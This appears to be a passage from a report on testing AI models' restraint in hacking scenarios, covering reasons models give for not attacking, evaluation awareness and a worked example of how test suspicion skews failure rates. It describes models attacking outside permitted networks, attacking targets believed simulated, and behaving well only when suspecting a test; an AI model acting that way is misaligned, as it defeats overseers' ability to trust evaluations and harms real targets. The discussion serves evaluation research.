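| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5's reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles it had met or expected, so it might well attack if those obstacles were gone. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that attacking would be wrong or outside its instructions, which is a better reason to expect it to hold back elsewhere.

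Moral competence differs from behaviour that merely looks right because a competent agent responds to the facts that make an act wrong. It should therefore stop when those facts are present and carry on when they are absent. Testers can look for this by removing practical obstacles to the wrongful act, or by running pairs of scenarios that differ in whether the target is inside the permitted network. A model that attacks in both scenarios has ignored the limit, while one that refuses in both may have learned only to avoid anything that resembles hacking.

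The reasons in the table come from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced their behaviour. They are most useful as predictions to check. If GPT-5.5 held back because of obstacles, removing the obstacles should change its score.

### When a system suspects a test

Opus 5.5 may also have scored well because it recognised that it was being tested. Newer Anthropic models more often reasoned that they might be in a test of alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the later models' improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

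Such suspicion is affecting what models do more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes figures from Anthropic's automated audits. In 32% of the transcripts for Opus 5 and 43% of those for Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model, signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test were connected to a specific choice it made.

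A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not in itself make the result wrong. If the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, it can be tested as usual. cheema calls this consistency evaluation invariance and argues that Anthropic has published little about how far Mythos 5.2 achieves it. The 43% figure does not show whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

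Suppose, as a worst case, that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, never suspects one in real use, and fails in 0.1% of test cases. If it suspects a test in 2% of test cases, its failure rate in real use will be almost the same, at 0.102% (0.001 / 0.98). If it suspects a test in 95% of them, all the failures come from the other 5%, and its failure rate in real use will be 2% (0.001 / 0.05).

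A model can also do worse in a test than it would in real use, because it may attack targets it believes are simulated, thinking nobody will be hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% in the table hard to interpret. Testers therefore need to know what a model believes about its situation as well as how often it suspects it is being tested.

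These concerns don't apply to a simple image classifier that takes one picture and returns "hands raised" or "hands not raised". It has no goals and cannot tell a test from real use, so it will return the same answer to the same picture on a range or in a war. It can still do worse in the field because battlefield pictures differ from test pictures, but testers can reduce that problem by using more realistic pictures. More realism may not be enough for a system that can recognise a test, since it may find clues that the testers overlooked. An army that connected the classifier to a language model for planning strikes would have to test for both problems.
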